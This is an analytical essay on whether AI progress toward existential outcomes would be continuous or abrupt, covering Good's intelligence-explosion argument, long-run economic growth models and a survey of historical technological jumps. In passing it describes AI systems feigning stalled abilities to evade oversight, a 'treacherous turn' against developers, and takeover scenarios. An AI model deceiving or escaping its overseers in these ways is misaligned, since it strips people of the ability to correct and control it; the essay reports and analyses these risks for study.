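# Continuous and discontinuous pathways to existential outcomes, and whether an intelligence explosion could come from outside present trends

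## What continuous and discontinuous mean here

Researchers who study humanity's long-run future try to reason from conditions they can measure now to outcomes that may be decades or centuries away. They are most concerned with existential outcomes, which are human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, for example because people lose control of their future to machines and never get it back. A causal pathway is the chain of causes that leads from present conditions to such an outcome. Forecasters often trace a pathway by extending a present trend, which is a measured quantity with a stated past rate of change, carried forward by a stated rule. If processor speed has doubled every two years, the rule might be that it will keep doubling every two years.

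A decisive link in the pathway may not exist yet. It may be a technology that nobody has invented, or an effect that appears only past some threshold. In that case, it is unclear what we can learn about the outcome from present trends.

In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a leading advocate of the view that powerful AI will arrive abruptly, used the trend in computer hardware to predict runaway machine intelligence by 2021. He had dropped that estimate by the time the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, objected to forecasts of this kind. Chalmers thought the main bottleneck was software, because researchers still had to find the right algorithms and in his view nobody had come close. The hardware trend was real, but the date also depended on software, which the trend didn't measure. A forecaster can still use such a trend to get some idea of how much computing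 power will be available when the algorithms are found, and so of how large the effect could be, but it is much less useful for estimating when that will happen.

### Three places where a break can lie

A discontinuity is a jump in the level of a quantity, or in its rate of change, that does not follow from the earlier trend. In arguments about AI, the word shifts between three meanings: a jump in the measured quantity, a change in the causes because a new factor appears, and an outcome so abrupt that institutions that worked last year no longer work this year.

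A steady cause can have a sudden effect. Suppose the water behind an earthen dam rises by a centimetre a day. For months nothing happens downstream. Then the water spills over the crest, cuts into the earth, and destroys the dam within hours. A forecaster who extended the trend would have predicted the water level correctly, but would not have foreseen the flood without also knowing the height of the dam.

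A new cause can also act slowly. Gunpowder was new to warfare, but the fifteenth-century arquebus fired more slowly than a crossbow and much less accurately. Gunsmiths needed centuries of smaller inventions to develop the rifle. So evidence of a break in one of these places is weak evidence of a break in another, and a forecaster who predicts a "discontinuity" has to specify where the break would occur.

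### Steep curves and real steps

Whether progress is fast is also a separate question from whether it is continuous. *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020) follows the AI researcher Paul Christiano in defining AI progress as discontinuous only if it involves a switch to a new growth mode, which would show up as a jump in what AI systems can do or in how quickly their abilities rise. On this definition, progress that follows one growth rule throughout is continuous, however fast it is. The usual example is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

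In the narrower sense, a growth mode is a period in which an economy grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. The definition above extends the term to hyperbolic growth. "Regime" is a safer word for the wider idea of a period in which one set of causes and one growth rule hold.

World economic output over the last 10,000 years shows how much hangs on the choice of rule. If a single hyperbola fits the whole series, the Industrial Revolution is a steep part of a curve that was already bending upward. Someone who thinks in millennia and expects steady exponential growth sees an explosion out of nowhere. *Modelling Continuous Progress* uses the first description, and therefore counts even the Industrial Revolution as continuous. (Whether the hyperbola really fits is an empirical question about the economic record.)

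Christiano's version of gradual change implies that world output will double within some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The essay illustrates the difference with a toy model of an economy that had been doubling roughly every 23 years. In one continuous run, the next doublings take nine years, then four, then about one. In the discontinuous run, they take 23 years, then 23 again, then about one. People in the continuous run would therefore see two faster doublings as warnings before the one-year doubling, while people in the discontinuous run would see none. Smoother progress in the model also departs from the old trend earlier, so "continuous" should not be taken to mean "slow" or "late". These numbers are only illustrative. They come from the second set of parameters tried, and the essay calls the assumption that they apply to the real economy "irresponsible".

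Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), makes the same distinction in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) by describing two kinds of cliff. The first is a step function, which jumps from low to high with nothing in between. The second looks like a step from a distance but is actually a very steep slope that passes through every height in between.

For Kulveit, the intermediate levels of capability matter most. If progress is continuous, there will be AI systems that are moderately general, or that try to deceive their developers but do it badly. Developers can study these systems, and they probably get more than one attempt at making a powerful system safe. His toy example is a large model whose developers constantly test it for deception during training. If its ability to deceive rises continuously, it cannot go from very bad at deception to lethally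 good in one training step, and the developers can slow down or stop when the test results start to climb. If the ability jumps discontinuously, the same tests show nothing until it is too late. Safety methods and empirical trends from before the jump also don't carry over to the systems that come after it.

When change is continuous, however fast, present measurements are evidence about what comes next, but they are not evidence about what follows a discontinuity. Kulveit thinks continuous change could still be dangerous, because people might align every individual AI system almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand.

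### How closely to look, and at what

There are good objections to giving this distinction so much weight. A commenter on Kulveit's essay asked how a discontinuity differs in practice from a continuous rise from a preschool child's intelligence to superintelligence (ability far beyond any human's) in 24 hours. Kulveit answered that a system able to learn that quickly would probably have had impressive predecessors, so the world would already look different, and that developers who control the training can still halt it. The commenter then proposed a harder case, in which someone thinks of a radically new learning algorithm tomorrow and trains it to preschool level on the first day and to superintelligence on the second. Kulveit held that sensible oversight could still catch it around human level. Another reader doubted this, since a misaligned system might pretend that its abilities had stopped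 improving.

The doubters seem right about the two-day case. A continuous slope helps only people who are measuring the right thing, can react in time and are willing to stop. Otherwise, the result is what the discussion published with *Modelling Continuous Progress* calls a "practical discontinuity", in which one project surges ahead without warning as far as the rest of the world can tell, even though its growth curve has no break. The two-day example also shows why we need to distinguish the places where a break can occur. Ability rises continuously, but the algorithm that causes the rise did not exist the day before.

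Whether a change looks continuous also depends on the scale. Almost any physical change is gradual at a fine enough scale, while the whole passage from stone tools to computers looks like a vertical line at a coarse enough one. What the change is plotted against matters as much. If an AI system starts to improve its own software, a plot of its power against the computing hardware it runs on goes straight up, because the hardware hasn't changed. A plot of the same events against time may show a slope. Kulveit makes a similar point about the Go-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero, whose jump in ability looks much less pronounced when plotted against the effort spent on learning than against time.

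According to one reply to Kulveit, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares accept that people will be able to draw some smooth curve through the arrival of powerful AI after the fact, but doubt that it will be the curve with the most practical impact or that anyone can identify it beforehand. Kulveit responded that he expects some curves to jump, mostly in dimensions nobody cares about.

Someone who picks the curve after the event can describe almost any history as continuous, so the two sides can't settle their dispute unless they fix the terms in advance. A forecaster who names the quantity, the growth rule and the time scale beforehand makes a claim that can turn out false, and can then state the size of any jump, for instance in years of progress at the earlier rate.

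### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The most influential candidate for a break in AI progress is the intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration that compresses years of advance into months or less, usually because AI improves AI. The British mathematician Irving John Good introduced the idea in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. His argument fits in a few lines:

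1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on.
5. So once the first such machine exists, machine intelligence will explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

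Good left the fourth step implicit, and Chalmers fills in the reasoning. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is among the things people can design. Because the machine is a better designer than people are, it can produce something more intelligent than anything people can design, including itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

Chalmers also restates the argument with time limits. He expects AI at least as intelligent as an average person before long, by which he means within centuries. He expects AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person soon after, within decades, and soon after that, AI at least as far beyond the best human mind as that mind is beyond a mouse's. Each premise applies only "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters (a nuclear war might set technology back), disinclination (people might decide against building such machines)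 and active prevention. The argument also assumes that intelligence is a single thing that one can compare across systems, which some critics deny.

Good's logic was sounder than his forecast that the machine would arrive by 2000, but it also has a gap. It doesn't specify how much better each generation would be than the last. If the improvements keep shrinking, or each generation takes longer to build than the one before, the sequence continues without an explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) writes that AI that improves AI may bring a burst of gains that soon fizzles out, speed up progress by a fixed multiple, or lead to runaway growth, depending on the equations of the feedback loop.

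Good's argument also doesn't settle whether the explosion would be discontinuous. He describes what happens once a machine far above human level exists. Such a machine would be sufficient for very fast progress, but AI research might or might not speed up gradually before then. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that doesn't start with a single machine. AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them. As they take over more research, they add to the effective research workforce, which then builds better systems that add to it further. Chan and colleagues call the resulting acceleration a "qualitative shift" from the largely steady progress of recent years, although its causes are already present. Whether it would be discontinuous by Christiano's definition depends on whether one growth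 rule covers the years before and after the shift.

Good linked the intelligence explosion to existential outcomes from the start. In a fuller version of his text, from a book excerpt on the e-book service Bookmate, he says the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers's quotation omits that condition. Chan and colleagues worry that the machine might not be docile enough, and name the marginalization or extinction of humanity as the extreme result.

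### From one machine to many

For years the best-known argument about AI risk centred on one machine that suddenly improves itself. Yudkowsky set out a version in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it at length in his book *Superintelligence*. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) identified three features of Bostrom's argument: the danger comes from a failure of alignment, AI abilities jump discontinuously, and existential catastrophe is a likely result.

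The jump explained how one system could gain a decisive advantage over everybody else, and why developers could not solve alignment by trial and error. It also supported the idea of a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong. Without a jump, weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people earlier and fail, which would reveal the problem.

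Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace then stopped assuming a jump but kept the alignment problem. In their scenarios, companies deploy misaligned AI systems throughout the economy, and human values gradually lose influence over the future. Adamczewski thought the two seemed agnostic about whether to call this an existential risk. Other writers turned to dangers that require neither a jump nor a failure of alignment: misuse of AI, war between great powers, and competition that erodes the values people care about. Adamczewski judged that these dangers are rarely existential in scale and noted that the arguments for them were generally less detailed than the early arguments.

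Gradual scenarios leave time to react, but that does not guarantee an effective reaction. One reader of Adamczewski's piece imagined how it could go wrong. Accidents worsen over years or decades, each followed by bitter political disputes, with bans in some countries and faster development in others, until an accident comes that nobody can undo. This is only a story, with no probability attached.

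The arguments changed less than it seems, because the older and newer camps agree on a lot. According to *Modelling Continuous Progress*, nearly everyone in the debate thinks progress would be very fast once AI had general human-level ability. They disagree about how AI would reach that point. Christiano expects AI to speed up research slightly, then significantly, and only later to transform it, with many systems around the world contributing. Yudkowsky's side sees self-improvement as closer to all-or-nothing, so one project could get far ahead of the others.

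The intelligence explosion has since returned to the centre of the discussion, and its proponents now rely on measured trends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists AI takeover as one challenge among many, alongside highly destructive technologies and the concentration of power. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought forward to 2027 their forecast of AI that can replace a company's human researchers, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They did so after METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. They published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano has also changed his view and now expects very rapid progress very soon,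 with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Christiano's case in particular shows why "continuous" should not be taken as reassuring.

Two questions sort most of these scenarios: whether the main cause is already present, and whether the outcome is abrupt.

| | Abrupt outcome | Gradual outcome |
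|---|---|---|
| **Main cause already present** | Today's AI systems automate AI research, set off an intelligence explosion and escape human control | Companies deploy misaligned AI across the economy, and human values slowly lose influence |
| **Main cause not yet present** | A new learning algorithm goes from untrained to superintelligent in two days | A future kind of AI takes over human decisions one institution at a time, over generations |

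## Projecting the long-run growth of the economy

The longest data series that forecasters use in this debate is world economic output, the value of everything people produce in a year. To project it, they choose a type of curve, fit it as closely as possible to the measurements, and extend it beyond the last one. The fitting is mechanical, but choosing the type of curve takes judgment, so two people with the same data can make very different forecasts.

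Nobody recorded output for most of the period. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) starts its series in 10,000 BCE with about 4 million people and assumes that each lived on $400 a year (in 1990 dollars), which gives a world output of $1.6 billion. Its figure for 2019 is $73.6 trillion. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so most of a series like this is in effect an estimate of population.

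### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) treats economic history as a series of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. His May 2000 revision uses 54 data points going back to two million BC, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long.

Hanson joins the modes with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES). If x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one, total output is

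(x^p + y^p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is an ordinary sum. When p is large, the total is close to the larger of the two modes, so the switch from one to the next is sharp. When p is near 0, the switch is gradual. The best fit has p = 2.4 for the switch from hunting to farming, which makes sense because hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour. For the switch to industry, p is 0.094. Farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farms.

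| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145-fold |

Hanson includes brain growth, though it isn't economic output, because he thinks it was the process that mattered before there were people. The date for industry is late because the switch is slow. In the fitted model, the industrial part of the economy overtakes the older part only in 2020.

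Hanson projects a further growth mode by assuming that the next speed-up will resemble the past ones. He divides the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups and gets new doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The date of the switch is harder to estimate. If the industrial mode lasts for as many of its own doublings as an earlier mode did, the switch comes in 2067, 2075 or 2120, depending on the earlier mode used. If he counts the growth of total output instead, two of the three dates are 1976 and 1996, which had already passed when he wrote.

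Hanson's result depends heavily on how he combines the modes. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short announcement of the work, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time between one month and four years, perhaps within 50 years. The May 2000 revision has "weeks, not years". By December 2000 he had changed this to "days, not years", but added that the evidence suggested it only weakly.

The world economy had hardly changed in two and a half years, but a second model in the May 2000 revision shows how the choice of model can change the projection. In this model Hanson adds the modes together, and needs an extra one, with a doubling time of 58 years, to reproduce the gradual start of industry. The extra mode splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller speed-ups, one about 15-fold and one about 4-fold. The industrial doubling time becomes 15 years, the same as in the announcement, and the next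 doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. With the CES formula there is no extra mode, so the projection is based only on large speed-ups, and all the estimates of the next doubling time cluster around two weeks. Yet the two models fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%.

Hanson preferred the CES model, but it did worse when he tested both on data up to 1900. It forecast a 22-fold rise in output by 2000, while the simple sum forecast 35-fold and the actual rise was 37-fold. It has not done well since then either. Its fitted numbers imply growth of about 5% a year after 2000, which would double output in about 13 years. In Roodman's series the doubling took 19. (De Long's series credits new and better goods with some extra growth, but that would close only part of the gap.)

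The hunting mode has very little data behind it. Hanson takes his population of half a million for about 750,000 BC from a 1984 paper. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) multiplied the area and population density given in that paper and got 9.65 million, more than Roodman's own series has for 10,000 BCE. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson concedes that the data on the early eras are "pretty poor", but still expects the economy to be doubling every month or faster within a century or so.

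Hanson's account of why growth modes exist seems more useful than his numbers. Some ways of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density. A new one starts in a small sector that grows at its own faster rate, and total growth speeds up only when that sector has become a large part of the economy. Scientific journals, for example, have doubled in number about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Someone counting journals in 1750 could have seen the later growth rate long before it appeared in total output. The cause of the next mode might likewise already exist on a small scale, and there would be little time left once it showed in the total. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had since two million BC.

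### A single accelerating curve

Hanson also fitted a single hyperbola to his data. It reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, so he rejected it. Other researchers think a hyperbola describes the record well enough to take seriously.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to two thousand years of world population. It reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they evidently chose as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The equation also applies to output. If y is output and a and b are positive constants,

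dy/dt = a·y^(1+b)

Dividing by y shows that the growth rate is a·y^b. If b were 0, the rate would be constant and growth would be exponential. With b above 0, a larger economy grows at a higher rate. To find the path over time, we can move the y terms to one side and integrate from a starting value y0 at time 0:

y^(−b) = y0^(−b) − a·b·t

As y grows, the left side shrinks. It reaches zero, which means that y is infinite, at

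t = 1/(a·b·y0^b)

Suppose b = 1 and the economy is growing at 2% a year, so that a·y0 = 0.02 and the blow-up is 50 years away. The first doubling takes 25 years. By then the growth rate has also doubled, so the second doubling takes 12.5 years, the third 6.25, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 50 years. For other values of b, each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the last.

Roodman gives an example of why growth might depend on size. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills would double output, and technology that is twice as good doubles it again, so output is 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so each input triples and output rises ninefold to 36. Standard growth models avoid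 this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the society is. Once the economy can also invest in technology, steady growth is very hard to get.

Roodman's full model adds random shocks to the curve, so a plague or a lucky invention can delay or advance later growth. He fits it to output since 10,000 BCE and estimates b at 0.55, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. The median year of explosion is 2047, give or take 16 years. If the model is right, the chance that no explosion ever comes is about 1 in 10^69. Changing which data are included moved the median year between 2041 and 2060.

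There are good reasons not to take 2047 as a forecast. When Roodman stops the series in 2000, the median explosion comes in 2031, 31 years later. With data through 2019, it is still 28 years away. The blow-up formula suggests why. The time left is 1/(b × g), where g is the current growth rate, a·y0^b. Leaving the shocks aside, an explosion in 2047 would require growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual growth had been about 3.7%, which puts the explosion around 2069.

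Roodman also checked whether the economic revolutions were just noise around the curve. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data and compared its projection with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the projections, while the values since 1990 were all low. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. The Industrial Revolution therefore remains a discontinuity, even though it looks like a small deviation from the smooth curve on a graph of 12,000 years.

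He doesn't believe in infinite output either, because new ideas take time to spread, people change their behaviour, and energy and natural resources are limited. When he added resources that the economy uses up to the model, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the infinite projection as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could spike or plunge. He names AI as the most plausible route to a new explosion.

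### Doubling times and the slowdown

In the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano makes the argument without fitting a curve. He lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, using De Long's estimates without the upward adjustment for new goods. The right-hand column below starts with the same first doubling time and halves it at each step, as the curve with b = 1 implies.

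| Doubling ended in | Actual length (years) | Length if each doubling took half as long (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 | 500 |
| 1765 | 200 | 250 |
| 1860 | 100 | 125 |
| 1900 | 40 | 63 |
| 1940 | 40 | 31 |
| 1960 | 20 | 16 |
| 1975 | 15 | 8 |
| 1995 | 20 | 4 |
| Unfinished when he wrote | over 20 | 2 |

The halving column projects an explosion in the year 2000. Until 1960 it stays surprisingly close to the real history, given that only its starting point can be adjusted. They diverge after that because the actual doubling that ended in 1975 was only slightly faster than the one before, and later doublings were slower.

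Christiano still thought that "the smart money" was on acceleration eventually resuming. He sketched doublings of 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 years, though he had little idea whether the sequence would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. A reader replied that growth had fallen from about 6% a year in 1965 to 3.5%, while the economy had doubled three times. Three doublings had always brought faster growth before, the reader argued, so growth might already have peaked. Christiano partly anticipates this objection in his post by arguing that projecting forty years of slowing growth indefinitely is also an extrapolation, and a more speculative one.

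The choice depends on why growth slowed. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) thinks that one theory can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of income per person over the last 150 years. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then, as societies became richer, people had fewer children, and extra output stopped producing extra people. If this is right, growth won't accelerate again unless something restores the link between output and the number of minds at work, as AI that does research might.

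In Hanson's view, an intelligence explosion would be the next in a series of rare jumps between growth modes. It would instead be a return to the old curve if long-run growth is hyperbolic, and the steady growth of the last few generations would be the exception that needs explaining. Hanson's jump would come with less warning, since the new mode could take over within about six years.

In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky argues that either reading makes an explosion this century plausible enough to consider. He thinks the case is somewhat weaker if it relies on growth modes, because there is no strong reason to expect them to follow a regular pattern. That seems right, but we would also need a causal argument to expect growth to return to a curve it has not followed for half a century.

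### Bad data and straight lines

The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that the early data can support the hyperbola. He thinks economic history is too varied for one variable and a few constants to describe it well. Growth before industrialization could have been exponential, or it could have been irregular with a rough upper limit in each era, which he finds the most likely alternative. Radiocarbon dating also suggests that farming accelerated growth separately in different regions.

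Roodman answered that critics and defenders of a curve both need to state an error model, meaning a rule for how far and in what way the data may stray from the curve. Without one, any curve can be said to fit, because the analyst can call every mismatch an error. An error model lets us calculate how probable the data are under each theory and check whether the leftover errors look random. Roodman also objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, although any b above 0 produces an explosion. But he accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes.

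Roodman is right about the method, but it can't supply missing facts. He raised and lowered the ancient figures by up to a factor of 2.7, and the projected date of the explosion only moved between 2043 and 2050. But that test shifts all the old numbers in the same direction, so it can't detect rises and falls that nobody recorded. He has conceded that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may not give more insight than verbal argument.

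The records since 1890 are much better, and they don't support the hyperbola. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) studies total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Economists use it as a rough measure of technology and usually assume it grows exponentially, so that each year's gain is proportional to the current level. The paper compares this with additive growth, in which the gain is the same number of units every year. If we set US productivity at 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since then, which was 2.5% growth at first but only about 1% after 60 years.

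When estimated on data from 1947–1983 and projected to 2019, the exponential model overshot, while the additive model stayed close to the actual path. A longer test with US data from 1890 began with 90% of the probability on exponential growth and ended with almost all of it on additive growth. The additive model also did better in most of the 23 countries examined, where the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger.

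In the equation for the hyperbola, a constant yearly gain would mean b = −1, so productivity has been growing more slowly than exponentially, let alone hyperbolically. This doesn't refute the hyperbola for earlier millennia, since the test starts after much of the acceleration had happened and covers productivity rather than total output. Jones and colleagues also say they can't rule out a weaker upward curve. But their result makes it hard to argue that ordinary productivity figures already show an explosion under way.

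The US productivity series also has a break. The yearly gain rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950 (with productivity in 1890 set at 1), and neither model could forecast this change. Additive growth describes the data well on each side of the break, but it can't be used to predict when the next break will come.

### When the causes behind a curve change

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) thinks that fitting curves to the past is the wrong way to approach an intelligence explosion. He lists processes, from chess programs to human evolution, whose growth follows no single rule, so people who forecast by analogy can pick whichever past case suits them. He would rather model the causes that produce each curve.

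Yudkowsky once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil about his graph of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power. The graph continued at the same rate past the point where a cheap computer would be as powerful as a billion human brains. Yudkowsky asked why the old rate would still hold if such machines existed. Kurzweil answered that machine superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks this gets the causes backwards, because engineers produce the trend, and faster engineers should produce a faster one.

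Suppose that computing speed doubles every 18 months when humans do the research, and that the researchers then run on the computers they design. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that takes 4.5, and computing speed reaches infinity after 36 months. This is the hyperbola with b = 1 again, but here it comes from a change in who does the research, and the earlier Moore's Law data would not show it. Yudkowsky thinks research would go substantially faster, though he doesn't take the 36-month figure literally.

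Yudkowsky connects his side of the dispute with the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in the 1970s that a pattern in past economic data can fail when a government tries to exploit it, because people change the behaviour that produced the pattern. More generally, a fitted pattern can fail when its causes change. The opposing position, the outside view, is to trust the record of similar past cases over a detailed story about the present one. Its defenders can point out that we can count transistors, but nobody has measured "difficulty" or "knowledge". Yudkowsky replies with an extreme case, asking whether minds that ran a million times faster than ours would still need 18 months to design the next generation of chips.

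The critique is a strong argument against projecting steady growth through such a change, but it also applies to Hanson and Roodman. Hanson assumes that whatever made past speed-ups similar in size will also shape the next one, and Roodman assumes that b stays constant for 12,000 years.

It also doesn't establish that an explosion would follow. Kurzweil suggested that the difficulty of improving chips might rise as fast as the intelligence of their designers. Yudkowsky thinks that would be an odd coincidence, but something like it may have happened with human researchers, since US productivity growth has not risen despite a large increase in research effort. Yudkowsky also suspects that in many fields, exponentially growing investment produces roughly constant yearly progress. He blames social factors that reduce the average contribution as a field grows, and faster minds might avoid those.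 But if the cause is instead that ideas get harder to find, AI researchers would face the same problem.

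## How often technologies have jumped off their trend

World output is a single series with only a handful of possible breaks, so we can't use it to estimate how common breaks are. Technologies provide many more series. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, collected cases in which a technology seemed to leap ahead of its past progress, to get a baseline for how often this happens. If such leaps are rare in other technologies, anyone who predicts one for AI needs a reason specific to AI.

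### Measuring a jump in years

To compare jumps in measures as different as building height and message speed, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) expresses each jump in years of progress at the old rate. The size of a jump is the time the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain, minus the time that actually passed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world's longest tunnel measured 5 km in 1920 and 20 km in 1980, and that a 60 km tunnel opens in 1990. If the trend was linear, the record had grown by 15 km in 60 years, or 0.25 km a year. The new tunnel adds 40 km, which is 160 years of progress at that rate. Only 10 years have passed, so the tunnel is 150 years ahead of the trend. If the trend was exponential, the record had doubled every 30 years. Tripling it takes about 1.6 doublings, or 48 years, so the tunnel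 is about 38 years ahead.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. The imaginary tunnel could be either, and two earlier records aren't enough to tell which. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* covers such cases. The researchers treat a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and lean towards exponential when in doubt. If progress speeds up, they start a new, faster trend only at the third point, so that the first jump still counts as a surprise. One of them then judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would include the new record. If so, they call the jump "robust".

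### What the search found

AI Impacts completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. It found 88 jumps equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and 39 of these were equal to a century or more. All the jumps were in 20 of the trends, and the other 18 had none. The researchers judged only 20 of the 88 jumps to be robust. Of these, 14 were equal to a century or more of progress, and those 14 came from ten events.

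| Event | What jumped | Years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
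| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying passengers or weapons across the Atlantic | 351 (for weapons) |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
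| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

The events have no single cause, but most improved one feature of a technology much more than its overall value. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled the holds, and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. In the wider data, trends in product features, such as ship size, also had more jumps, with an average of 4.6 each compared with 0.7 for all other trends.

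Sometimes progress in one quantity mattered only once another quantity passed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not compete with ocean liners until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first nonstop crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner's. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had been able to fly that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. The ballistic missile jumped for a similar reason, because a missile that coasts most of the way has to be extremely fast to cross an ocean. Grace thinks an observer who tracked the speed of rockets as well as aeroplanes could plausibly have predicted that jump. An observer could get the same kind of warning of Hanson's growth modes, since each starts in a small sector that grows faster than the rest.

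Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon, though not indefinitely. The Egyptians raised the height record from 62.5 to 146.5 metres within about a century of Djoser's pyramid, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

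Some famous technologies departed little from their trends. Penicillin did not make US deaths from syphilis fall abruptly below their trend. Chess programs never made ten years' worth of progress in a single jump between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in image recognition, although that comparison uses just two years of data.

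### Why the counts are not a probability

About 32% of the trends contain a robust jump worth a century of progress. The researchers chose cases because somebody suspected a jump. They asked for suggestions on social media, offered a bounty for good ones and searched for images of abrupt graphs. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends, and the 32% is not an estimate of the chance that AI will make such a jump.

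The figure also depends on the question. In any given year, an average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a robust, century-sized jump. Such jumps made up about 1.4% of new data points but accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend. A forecaster asking whether AI will jump around the time it reaches human level needs a figure closer to 0.1% than to the 32%, because a jump at one particular stage is much less likely than a jump at some point in a long history.

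Even the number of jumps depends on which curve is fitted to the past data. With the usual linear and exponential trends, the Royal Navy's largest warships had 17 jumps of at least ten years' progress between 1637 and 1876, eleven in tonnage and six in weight. With a hyperbola they had none, and the *Great Eastern*'s jump falls from 400 years to 11 or 13. The hyperbola fits the past well, but it reaches infinity in the late 1860s, and shipbuilders apparently took about forty years to build anything larger than the *Great Eastern*. It would therefore have been useless for predicting the size of the next ship.

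### Nuclear weapons and the missing cause

Nuclear energy caused the largest of the ten jumps, and there was no sign of it in the earlier trend. The earlier gains came from chemistry, which over about a thousand years had improved explosives from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to a little under twice its power.

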